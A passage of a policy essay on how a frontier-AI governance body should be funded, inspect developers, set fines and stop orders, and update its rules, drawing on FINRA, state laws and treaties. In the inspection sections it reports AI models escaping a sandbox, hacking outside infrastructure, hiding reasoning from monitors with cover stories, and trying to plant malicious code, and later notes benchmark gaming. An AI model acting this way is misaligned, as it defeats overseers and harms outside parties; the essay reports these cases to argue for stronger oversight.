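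Governments could also pay for much of this, as Britain does. Writing standards should cost less than running evaluations, since it doesn't require thousands of tests on expensive chips. A modest public grant could therefore pay for the standards without company money, even if a levy had to pay for the testing.

The objection is stronger for access and expertise than for money. Only the developers can supply their unreleased models, and they employ much of the talent. The Council on Foreign Relations paper accepts that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing, but says industry cannot supply a neutral convener to lead the design.

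### Capture by incumbents against their rivals

Leading companies can also use a strict regulator to keep others out. Gomez accuses the largest American AI companies of this, calling them a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing the rules for everyone else while deciding how fast the technology advances. He compares them to European car makers, who in 1985 sought an exemption from competition law, arguing that modern cars were too complex and too critical to safety for just anyone to sell or service.

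Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has also called the companies' policy "cartel-like", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination. Companies setting up a joint organisation would probably talk privately whether or not they wanted a cartel, so the talks prove little about motive.

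Common standards serve the leading companies' commercial interests. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points out that different rules in each country would break up a large uniform market. A small developer might gain even more from a single set of rules, since it can least afford to comply with twenty. But it would gain only if the rules suited its products as well as they suited those of the companies that wrote them.

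Even fair rules can hurt small developers, mainly through fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million per model, they add 0.5 percent to the cost of a model that takes $2 billion to train, but 50 percent to the cost of one that takes $20 million. Thomas's reply that compliance costs little compared with the billions needed for a frontier model therefore holds only for companies that spend billions, not for a small company that adapts an existing model to read X-rays.

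The simplest protection is a threshold that exempts most small developers. The body should base it on what a model can do, not on the company's size, because a small company's model could also help someone make a pathogen. If a small company's model crosses the threshold, the body can test it for free and cover the cost from the levy, most of which the largest developers would pay. It should also publish what a newcomer must do to qualify, which the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do for rating agencies.

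Open-weight developers have a different problem, because users can download, modify and run their models themselves. The developer cannot switch a model off or watch how people use it after release, so it could not comply if the body required either. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Cohere joined a letter defending open-weight models, whose 77 signatories included Google and OpenAI. Their support is some evidence that the leading companies don't all want to shut such models out, though signing a letter takes little effort.

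A ban on releasing the weights of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen may be justified, since nobody can recall the copies. But the ban would also benefit rival developers by removing a competing product from the market. Board members with ties to those developers should therefore not vote on it, and the body should publish the evidence that a less restrictive rule would not be safe enough.

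## Give the body power to inspect and to penalise

Even when a governance body no longer depends on developers for money, it still depends on them for access to their models. It also needs a way to make them act on what it finds. Penalties work better alongside inspections, because a penalty deters a company only to the extent that the company expects inspectors to catch violations.

### What inspectors must be able to see

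Hassabis's plan centers on models that a developer is about to release. Those models need testing, but they are no longer the strongest in existence. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills's sources are anonymous, but neither company disputes their account in the replies she reports.

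Some people at the companies think future frontier models should be kept internal. That would keep them away from criminals, but the models would still write code, run experiments and act on the company's network. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A governance body whose powers began at release would have no power over such a model. Worse, if it blocked a release, the developer could go on using the model to build the next one.

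Internal models have already harmed outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The body should therefore be able to test a model as soon as its developer starts using it widely, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it.

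Inspectors also need full records, rather than summaries, of how the developer trained the model, which safety tests it failed and who overruled the safety staff. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, while running in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox until it could post the result. OpenAI concluded that monitors have to follow an agent through a whole task, because a model can string together steps that each look harmless. An inspector who received only the final result, or a sample of the steps, could easily miss such a sequence.

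Developers should have to report serious incidents within days, and the body should be able to interview staff without their managers present. FAA engineers never asked about Boeing's simulator test because nobody had told them it existed. An inspector who can ask an engineer "what worried you this month?" is more likely to hear about such a test.

### Binding access to funding

If a developer grants access voluntarily, one release at a time, the body can't inspect models that the developer never intends to release. The developer also chooses which version to show, and it can refuse access just after an accident, when the body needs it most.

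A government can force a company to hand over evidence after an accident, but this takes time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state began investigating only after the models had broken into another company.

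A voluntary body could get earlier access by contract, which is one way to carry out the Council on Foreign Relations paper's proposal to pair money with access. Each developer would sign for five years and pay the first two years' contribution into an account it does not control. The contract would list what the body may inspect, including internal models above a set capability, and give the developer five working days to give access to each item. If the developer refused, the body would keep the money, publish the refusal and be able to ask a court to order the inspection. If the developer stopped paying, the body would keep its right of access until the contract ended.

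The contract would still bind only companies that sign it, and the least careful developer might not sign. A legislature can solve this by making access a condition of training or running any model above the threshold.

### The limits of current tests

Access to a model does not guarantee a reliable judgement of it. The Council on Foreign Relations paper identifies three weaknesses in current testing.

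Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models eventually answer nearly every question correctly. If two models score 99 and 100 out of 100, the scores can't show how far either model's abilities extend beyond the test's hardest question.

Test reports often leave out the uncertainty in their results. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 hacking tasks. On another 100 tasks of the same kind, it could plausibly complete 40 to 60, so if the threshold is 55, the result doesn't show whether the model is above or below it. That range reflects only chance in which tasks the testers picked, and testers with better tools might have got the model to complete 70.

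Models also change after the test. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new software or let it work for days instead of minutes. Kahn reports that OpenAI found its evaluations had missed some of the risks of long-running agents.

Researchers have long relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, inspectors should give less weight to a model's account of its actions and more to logs of what it did.

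For these reasons the Council on Foreign Relations paper recommends certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than one model's score on one day. Inspectors would check, for example, whether the developer retests a model after every substantial update, records everything its agents do and can shut them down quickly. The paper also recommends that the body state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

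This is the better approach for systems that change every few weeks, but a company can follow a useless procedure perfectly, and checking paperwork is easier than checking models. The body should therefore test the process itself. It could add a simulated break-in to an agent's logs and time how long the developer's staff take to notice. If they need three days, the procedure has failed, even if it is well documented. The body should also keep running its own tests of dangerous abilities, because good monitoring won't help much if nobody knows what the model can do. It also needs a procedure for replacing those tests as they go out of date.

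### Protecting the developers' secrets

An inspector with access to every frontier developer would hold information that no single company has. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that the body would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. FINRA is no guide to this problem, because its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset.

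The simplest way for the body to protect developers' secrets is to hold fewer of them. Inspectors can test a model at the developer's site, on isolated machines that the body controls, so that the weights stay with the developer. A different team can inspect each company, so that one disloyal employee cannot copy every company's secrets. Only a few senior staff need to compare results across developers.

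Security rules can also obstruct an inspection. Illinois's new law, for instance, lets a developer stop its auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the building. Those limits make theft harder, but an auditor without notes will struggle to support a critical finding or compare this year's answers with last year's. It would be better to let inspectors keep full notes on a secure machine owned by the body, even if it never leaves the developer's premises.

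The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes deciding in advance who may see what. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings about its own model, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. A small group with security clearances would pass on what the intelligence agencies know about threats, so that evaluators could improve their tests without the government writing them. Settling these categories early is important because, as the paper notes, national-security designations expand when nobody has defined them, and an embarrassing result could then be made secret just for convenience.

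The body must also protect outsiders from its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber testing, according to Axios. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which other people might then have installed. Testing a model's hacking ability on a machine with an open internet connection could cause the kind of accident that inspections are meant to prevent.

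### How large a fine would have to be

Worley's payoff game shows how much a penalty would have to achieve. Two companies each spend $1 trillion developing AGI for a market worth $4 trillion. If one gets there first, it takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and each makes a $1 trillion profit. Both have promised to hold back for safety, and each must decide whether to race in secret.

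| One company's average profit, in trillions of dollars | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 1 | −1 |
| It races | 3 | 1 |

Racing makes a company $2 trillion better off than holding back, whatever its rival does. It raises the company's profit from $1 trillion to $3 trillion if the rival holds back, and turns a $1 trillion loss into a $1 trillion profit if the rival races.

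The two profits also add up to $2 trillion in every case, so the companies as a group gain nothing by holding back. Restraint benefits everyone else, but in this game it gives the companies no financial reason to set up a strict body for themselves.

Suppose a governance body has probability p of catching a company that races and fining it F. The company expects to lose p × F, so the fine deters it only if p × F is more than $2 trillion. If the body catches and punishes half of all violations, the fine must exceed $4 trillion, which is the value of the entire market.

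No company could pay that. If the most the body can take is the winner's profit of $3 trillion, p must be more than two thirds. This is hard to achieve because p covers every step from discovery to payment. A body that has an 80 percent chance each of noticing a violation, proving it and winning the appeal will punish only about 51 percent of violations.

Even a guaranteed fine may come too late to stop a race. Suppose both companies are racing and the winner will be fined its whole profit. A company that races has an even chance of making nothing or losing $1 trillion, for an average loss of $0.5 trillion. If it holds back while its rival races, it loses the full $1 trillion, so it is better off racing. A fine limited to profits can keep two companies from breaking an agreement that both expect to last, but it can't stop them once each expects the other to race.

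### Testing the assumptions

Worley's numbers are illustrative, and several of the assumptions behind them raise the required fine. The most important is that the winner takes the whole market. If the first company to finish instead gets 60 percent of the market and the other gets 40 percent, racing gains only $0.4 trillion, and a fine with a 50 percent chance of being paid must exceed $0.8 trillion. That is a fifth of the original figure, but still more than any regulator could collect from most companies.

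The game also leaves out things that would make racing less attractive. A company that broke a safety promise might lose its customers' trust or its best researchers, and its executives might fear dying in a catastrophe they had caused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which does count the firms' own losses from a disaster, restraint can hold without any fine when the risk is high enough.

Other omissions make fines look more effective than they are. A company that borrowed its $1 trillion and lost the race has nothing left to pay with. Court cases take years, and a fine due in 2032 may not worry an executive who expects to win in 2028. The first company with AGI might also have enough economic and political power to resist paying.

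For humanity as a whole, Worley assigns a payoff of minus infinity if either company races and plus infinity if both hold back. This assumes that racing always ends in catastrophe and that restraint always prevents it. In Gan's model, however, a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe remains even when the labs follow one rule. Infinite payoffs also make it impossible to compare two designs, because they would justify any measure that made a race even slightly less likely, whatever its drawbacks.

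### What stop orders and exclusion add

Besides fines, Worley lists inspections, public criticism, shared discoveries and the forced shutdown of an AGI that a company built by breaking the agreement. Sharing discoveries would reduce the reward for racing by shrinking the winner's lead. Shutdown would change a company's incentives most, because it would lose the AGI itself.

Suppose the body has a 60 percent chance of catching a company that races. It bars any company it catches from the market, and the other company can then sell to everyone if it has kept its promise. Racing against a rival that holds back now earns $0.6 trillion on average, less than the $1 trillion from holding back too. If the rival races, holding back earns $1.4 trillion on average, because the rival will probably be barred, while racing earns about $0.3 trillion. Holding back is better in both cases, and this is true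 whenever the chance of being caught is above one half, provided that the body catches each company independently of the other. Barring companies from the market can therefore stop a race that no fine limited to profits could stop.

The threat of exclusion deters violations only if companies believe the body would carry it out. Barring one of two leading developers would give the other a monopoly, and customers who depended on the barred model would lobby against the decision. The body therefore needs smaller penalties that it would be willing to use. For a first serious violation, it might switch off one dangerous function, such as help with biology, and let the rest of the model run. If the company did not fix the problem, the body could suspend the whole model for 30 days. It would reserve permanent exclusion for a company that hid a dangerous model or defied an earlier order.

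Another advantage of suspension over a fine is that it costs the company more when the company stood to gain more. If a model earns $50 million a day, a 30-day suspension costs the company $1.5 billion, and no one has to calculate the right amount.

The body also needs the power to issue stop orders before any harm occurs, because a fine imposed after a pandemic would not bring back the people who died. The Commerce Department's order forcing Anthropic to disable Fable 5 showed that a government can stop a released model quickly, at least if the model runs on its developer's servers. For open-weight models, the order has to come before release.

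Stop orders should also cover internal models, but they need not end all work on a model. An order might cut the model's connection to the internet, limit how many copies run at once or forbid the company to use it to build a successor, while still letting safety researchers study it. Developers must keep their logs during a stop order so that inspectors can find out what went wrong. Because stop orders are so powerful, the body's power to issue them should be limited, and developers should be able to appeal quickly.

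### FINRA's fines

Experience with FINRA suggests that large companies can come to treat fines as a routine expense. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. If compliance costs a firm $5 million a year and it is fined $10 million once every four years, ignoring the rule saves it $10 million over those four years.

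This is only Bennett's view, but he ran the department that sought the fines. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that pay its bills over the investors it should protect, and whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Although these are only accusations, they suggest that a body may rarely impose its strongest penalties on its largest members, which would be a serious weakness in an industry where nearly every member is large.

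### The three state laws

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose risks and penalise those that do not. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to register from 2027 and to publish a safety framework from 2028.

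| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every 3 months | Normally every 3 months | Normally every 3 months |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| State's right to test a model | No | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
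| Largest fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risk from that use. This improves on rules that apply only once a model is released, but the state still has to rely on the developer's own reports.

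The developer also sets its own thresholds. Since it can be fined for breaking the promises in its framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep them vague.

Illinois also requires an independent audit. The auditor must have experience with frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so a strict auditor may lose the next contract, much as a strict credit rating agency would have lost business. The audit also covers only compliance with the law and the framework, not the quality of the framework itself. The law entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the report. The audit would be much more useful if the state assigned the auditors and received the full report.

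The laws define a critical safety incident too narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model, or a model could break into another company's servers, and the developer might not have to report it. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 shows that lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That was a mistake, because near misses can alert a regulator to a danger before it harms anyone.

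Whistleblower protection is also narrow. The new Illinois law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something dangerous would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California's lawmakers removed protections for contractors from their bill.

The fines are far too small to deter a large developer. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and about what Thomas says a good AI engineer costs for a year. If a company expects to be fined for half its violations, a $1 million fine deters only those worth less than $500,000 to it. SB 53's penalty section, *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), does not raise the limit for repeat offenders. California's analysis records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison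 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million. Even the original sums would have been small compared with a $2 billion contract.

Smaller developers may escape these fines. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the penalty sections apply only to large ones. A company that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything could train a frontier model, hide an incident and owe no fine under those sections.

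Only the state attorneys general can seek the main penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on how many people the states assign to it. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general created a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws, so they could hire more staff without using taxpayers' money.

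States can also pool what they learn. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential safety reports between states. That would help a small office spot patterns, but the reports could then be stolen from any state that received them.

New York's and Illinois's laws include a requirement that resembles a license, since a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and doesn't cover whether the model is safe. The specific fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

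Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The RAISE Act lets the oversight office write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements, so requiring a kill switch would probably take a new law. That law should also say who can order a company to use the switch.

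## Set a procedure for changing the rules as safety research advances

All three state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in the statute itself, so changing it would normally take a vote of the legislature. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, the laws won't cover it until legislators act. A governance body needs a faster way to update its rules that developers can't use to quietly weaken them.

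### How far AI moves during one rule cycle

The evaluation group METR tracks AI progress by measuring time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model usually works several times faster than the people, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean it works alone for eight hours.

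*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon of the best public models is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a body updates a rule every T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) between updates. The last column of the table uses a slower pace because METR (2026) estimated in January that the long-run doubling time is six or seven months.

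| Months between updates | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 | 100 times | 11 times |

The trend is more certain than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. With a 10 percent error in the doubling time, the time horizon would still grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. By contrast, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from under 2 hours to over 20.

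The pace may also change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Progress on everyday work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own.

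A hundredfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model a hundred times more dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model's safeguards hold or whether it will help a stranger make a pathogen. Nor is every tenfold increase equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

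Tests of AI capability can quickly become outdated. METR introduced its measure in March 2025 and later enlarged the set of tasks, but by May 2026 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few tasks that long. A statute that named those tasks would have needed an amendment after 14 months.

A body would have to review its tests every three or four months to keep the horizon from more than doubling between reviews, and Hassabis's plan suggests quarterly updates. A body could hardly review its tests much more often, since METR says that evaluating one model takes at least one to two weeks.

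### FINRA's two tracks

FINRA changes most of its rules slowly. As FINRA describes the process, a proposal can come from a brokerage, an investor, its own staff or the SEC. Staff work out the details and likely costs, advisory committees comment, and the board decides whether to go ahead. The board may ask for public comments first, usually for one to two months. FINRA then files the proposal with the SEC, which generally takes comments for another 21 days.

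The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets deadlines for the SEC. Within 45 days of publishing the proposal, or 90 with an extension, the SEC must approve it, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. Those proceedings must end within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses a deadline, the proposal counts as approved. Membership is compulsory, so brokerages must follow approved rules even if they object.

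Two months of early comments, 240 days of SEC review and a month's notice before the rule starts add up to almost eleven months. The AI time horizon would grow about eightfold over that period. The SEC does sometimes use its extra time, as it did in February 2024 when considering a plan to make firms report bond trades within one minute instead of 15, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*.

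On the fast track, a change takes effect on the day FINRA files it. This track covers fees, internal administration, interpretations of existing rules and other categories the SEC has specified. For the next 60 days, the SEC can suspend the change and open proceedings. But FINRA itself decides whether a change belongs on this track, and a suspension doesn't undo anything that happened while the change was in force.

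Many fast-track changes are as harmless as the law intends, but some matter more. In one SEC notice (2024), FINRA said that its change brought "clarity and consistency" to its rules without burdening firms. But in June 2025, about six months after the appeals court ruled for Alpine Securities, FINRA used the fast track to delay when certain expulsions take effect (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2025). That change protected firms and was probably sensible, but it altered FINRA's strongest penalty.

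In Thomas's April design, the minor updates that take effect immediately include changes to benchmarks and testing methods. That would be fast enough, but such changes are among the easiest ways to weaken a rule, and they would get the least checking.

### The Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) shows how governments can tighten a treaty without ratifying it again. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years, and governments can then adjust the limits.

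The treaty's secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Governments first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An approved adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

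The members adjusted the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After the adjustments, richer countries had to cut their use to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from uses that the members agreed were essential. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound every member the following September.

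The procedure is quick for a treaty but slow for AI. The first set of adjustments was adopted on June 29, 1990 and took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows a similar eight-month gap for the 1995 set. With six months' notice before the meeting, the whole process takes at least 14 months, and the AI time horizon would grow about 15-fold in that time.

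Adjustments can change the limits only for chemicals that the treaty already lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments were willing to be outvoted on how fast to phase out CFCs, but they kept control over which industries the treaty could regulate.

The voting rule also determines who can block a change. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few heavy consumers could block a change. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced this test with the separate majorities of developing and other countries. Weighting votes by computing power in an AI body would create a worse version of the original problem, since two or three developers could block any rule that affected them.

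### Silence as consent, and rules that loosened

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, changed what happens when governments do nothing about an amendment. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. None of the six sets of amendments that members adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force, because too few governments completed the paperwork.

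The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance. A government proposes a change to the technical rules, the IMO circulates it for six months, and a committee open to all members adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Governments then have a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The change takes effect six months after that period ends, unless more than a third of governments object or the objecting governments' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects is not bound by the change.

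Even the shortest version takes two years, long enough for AI time horizons to grow a hundredfold. The useful part for an AI body is the default. Under the old convention, a busy or reluctant government could stop a safety rule by ignoring it, but under the new one it had to object openly.

The American rules on recombinant DNA went in the other direction, from strict to lenient. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one.

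An advisory committee reviewed proposed changes to the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA research, and the NIH director decided whether to adopt them. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding, but companies that took no federal money didn't have to follow them. Researchers then gathered evidence that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of this work was unlikely to survive in people or cause an epidemic. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

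This is a good precedent for writing strict rules under uncertainty and relaxing them when the danger turns out to be small. But the biologists were studying a strain that changed little from year to year, whereas evidence that one frontier model is safe is a much weaker guide to the safety of its successor. An AI body should therefore expect to loosen its rules more slowly than the NIH did, and for particular kinds of model rather than for the whole field.

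### What belongs in the statute and what in an annex

The legislature should keep control of the decisions that research can't settle. These include the body's primary aim, the limit on catastrophic risk, the duties of developers, the penalties, the right to appeal and the procedure for changing the rules. If the body could change that procedure itself, none of the other protections would be secure.

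A technical annex, which the body can change without a new law, should contain whatever is likely to go out of date. It would list the tests, the number of attempts, the testers' tools and skills, and the thresholds of computing power or test scores that make a model count as frontier, including the 10²⁶ figure.

Some thresholds are partly technical and partly political. The pathogen test's threshold of 1 in 200, for example, depends on the scientific question of how often a real attacker would succeed and the political question of how much risk the public will accept. The statute should therefore state the acceptable risk in terms of deaths and probability. The annex would translate that risk into a test score, and the body would publish the calculation so that a court could check whether the score still matched the law.

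In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. Congress would need to authorise a faster process for the annex. If a private SRO drafts the annex, a public official should also sign each change, because of the private nondelegation doctrine. Copying the SEC's deadline, after which silence counts as approval, would be risky because a court might find that no official had made a decision.

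### Review dates, triggers and rules that expire

A busy governance body will put off reviewing its rules unless the review dates are fixed. It should review the tests every three months and the thresholds every six months, and the legislature should review the statute every two years. Each review should end in a published decision, even if the decision is to change nothing.

The body should start a review immediately after a serious accident or near miss, without waiting for the next scheduled date. It should do the same when a second team replicates a result showing that a dangerous model can pass a test or that a test is blocking safe models. In either case, the body would then have 14 days to decide whether to act.

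It helps to name these triggers in advance, when nobody knows which company they will affect. Qiao and colleagues also recommend setting capability thresholds before deployment when the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse. But triggers work only if the body finds out when they have been met. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

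A scientific panel of perhaps nine people should report what the evidence shows and how confident its members are. Someone other than the director should appoint them for staggered terms, and they should have no financial ties to developers. The governance body would then decide what to do and answer the panel in writing. The Montreal Protocol divides the work in much the same way. The law should require the panel's reports to be published automatically, with only the details that would help an attacker removed. Otherwise the body could withhold a warning, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it kept its experts' concerns about the Detroit reactor from Michigan's governor.

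In an emergency, the director should be able to sign a rule that takes effect immediately and lapses after 90 days. That is long enough to repeat an experiment, take a month of public comments and write a permanent rule. The director could renew the emergency rule once, if the panel agreed. A developer might try to stall until the rule lapsed, so the 90 days should stop running while any developer is late in supplying data the body has requested.

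The body should publish an explanation of every change that states who asked for it, what evidence supports it and why the body rejected the main objections. FINRA links its requests for comments to its later answers, so a reader can follow a proposal from start to finish. An AI body could do that cheaply, and it would make it easier to notice a change that suited only one developer.

### Whether tightening should be faster than loosening

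The main argument for tightening rules quickly is that the body can lift an unnecessary rule later, but if a necessary rule is missing even briefly, a developer could release a dangerous model's weights, which can't be recalled. Developers will also pay people to argue for looser rules year-round, and few people will be paid to argue the other side.

But a body that tightens rules easily and loosens them with difficulty will accumulate bad ones. Suppose it tightens its rules four times a year and one of those changes proves unnecessary. If repeal takes a year after someone discovers the mistake, about one such rule will be awaiting repeal at any time. If repeal takes five years, there will be about five. Slow loosening is therefore tolerable, but a procedure that almost never loosens rules would repeat the excess caution that critics see in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

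If rules are slow to repeal, officials may also be reluctant to adopt them. A director who thinks a rule will last for a decade will want strong evidence before signing it, and strong evidence of a catastrophe may come too late. Stricter rules can also reduce safety. If a rule penalised developers whenever a model wrote down a dangerous thought, they might train their models to hide such thoughts, and inspectors would lose useful evidence.

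The body can tighten rules very quickly in an emergency because those changes expire automatically, and it must make the case again with better evidence to keep them. Permanent changes, whether they tighten or loosen a rule, should go through the slower process, with the same comment period and the same 120-day deadline. Loosening a rule should also require the panel to find that the risk would stay below the statutory limit. If the body misses the deadline on a request to loosen a rule, the rule stays in force, but the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

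### How rule changes go wrong

A change that looks minor can greatly weaken a rule. A developer might ask the body to cut the pathogen test from 600 attempts to 200 to save time, while keeping the threshold at 1 in 200. A model with twice the permitted rate would then have a 13 percent chance of passing, up from about 0.2 percent. Giving testers less time, weaker tools or less training could have a similar effect.

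The body should therefore classify a change by its effect, not its label. Before adopting a change, it could apply the new rule to the stored results of earlier models, and retest a few models if the testing tools had changed. If a model that used to fail would now pass, the change loosens the rules and must take the slower route. FINRA labels its own rule changes and leaves the SEC 60 days to object. That practice would be dangerous here because a developer could release a model under the weaker rule on the first day.

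Developers can also train towards a test, sometimes without meaning to. METR points out that developers can train a model on any task a computer can grade. *How to game the METR plot* adds that in 2025 only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, the important one at the time, and that their topics were public. A developer that wanted an impressive result could have trained its model on similar tasks.

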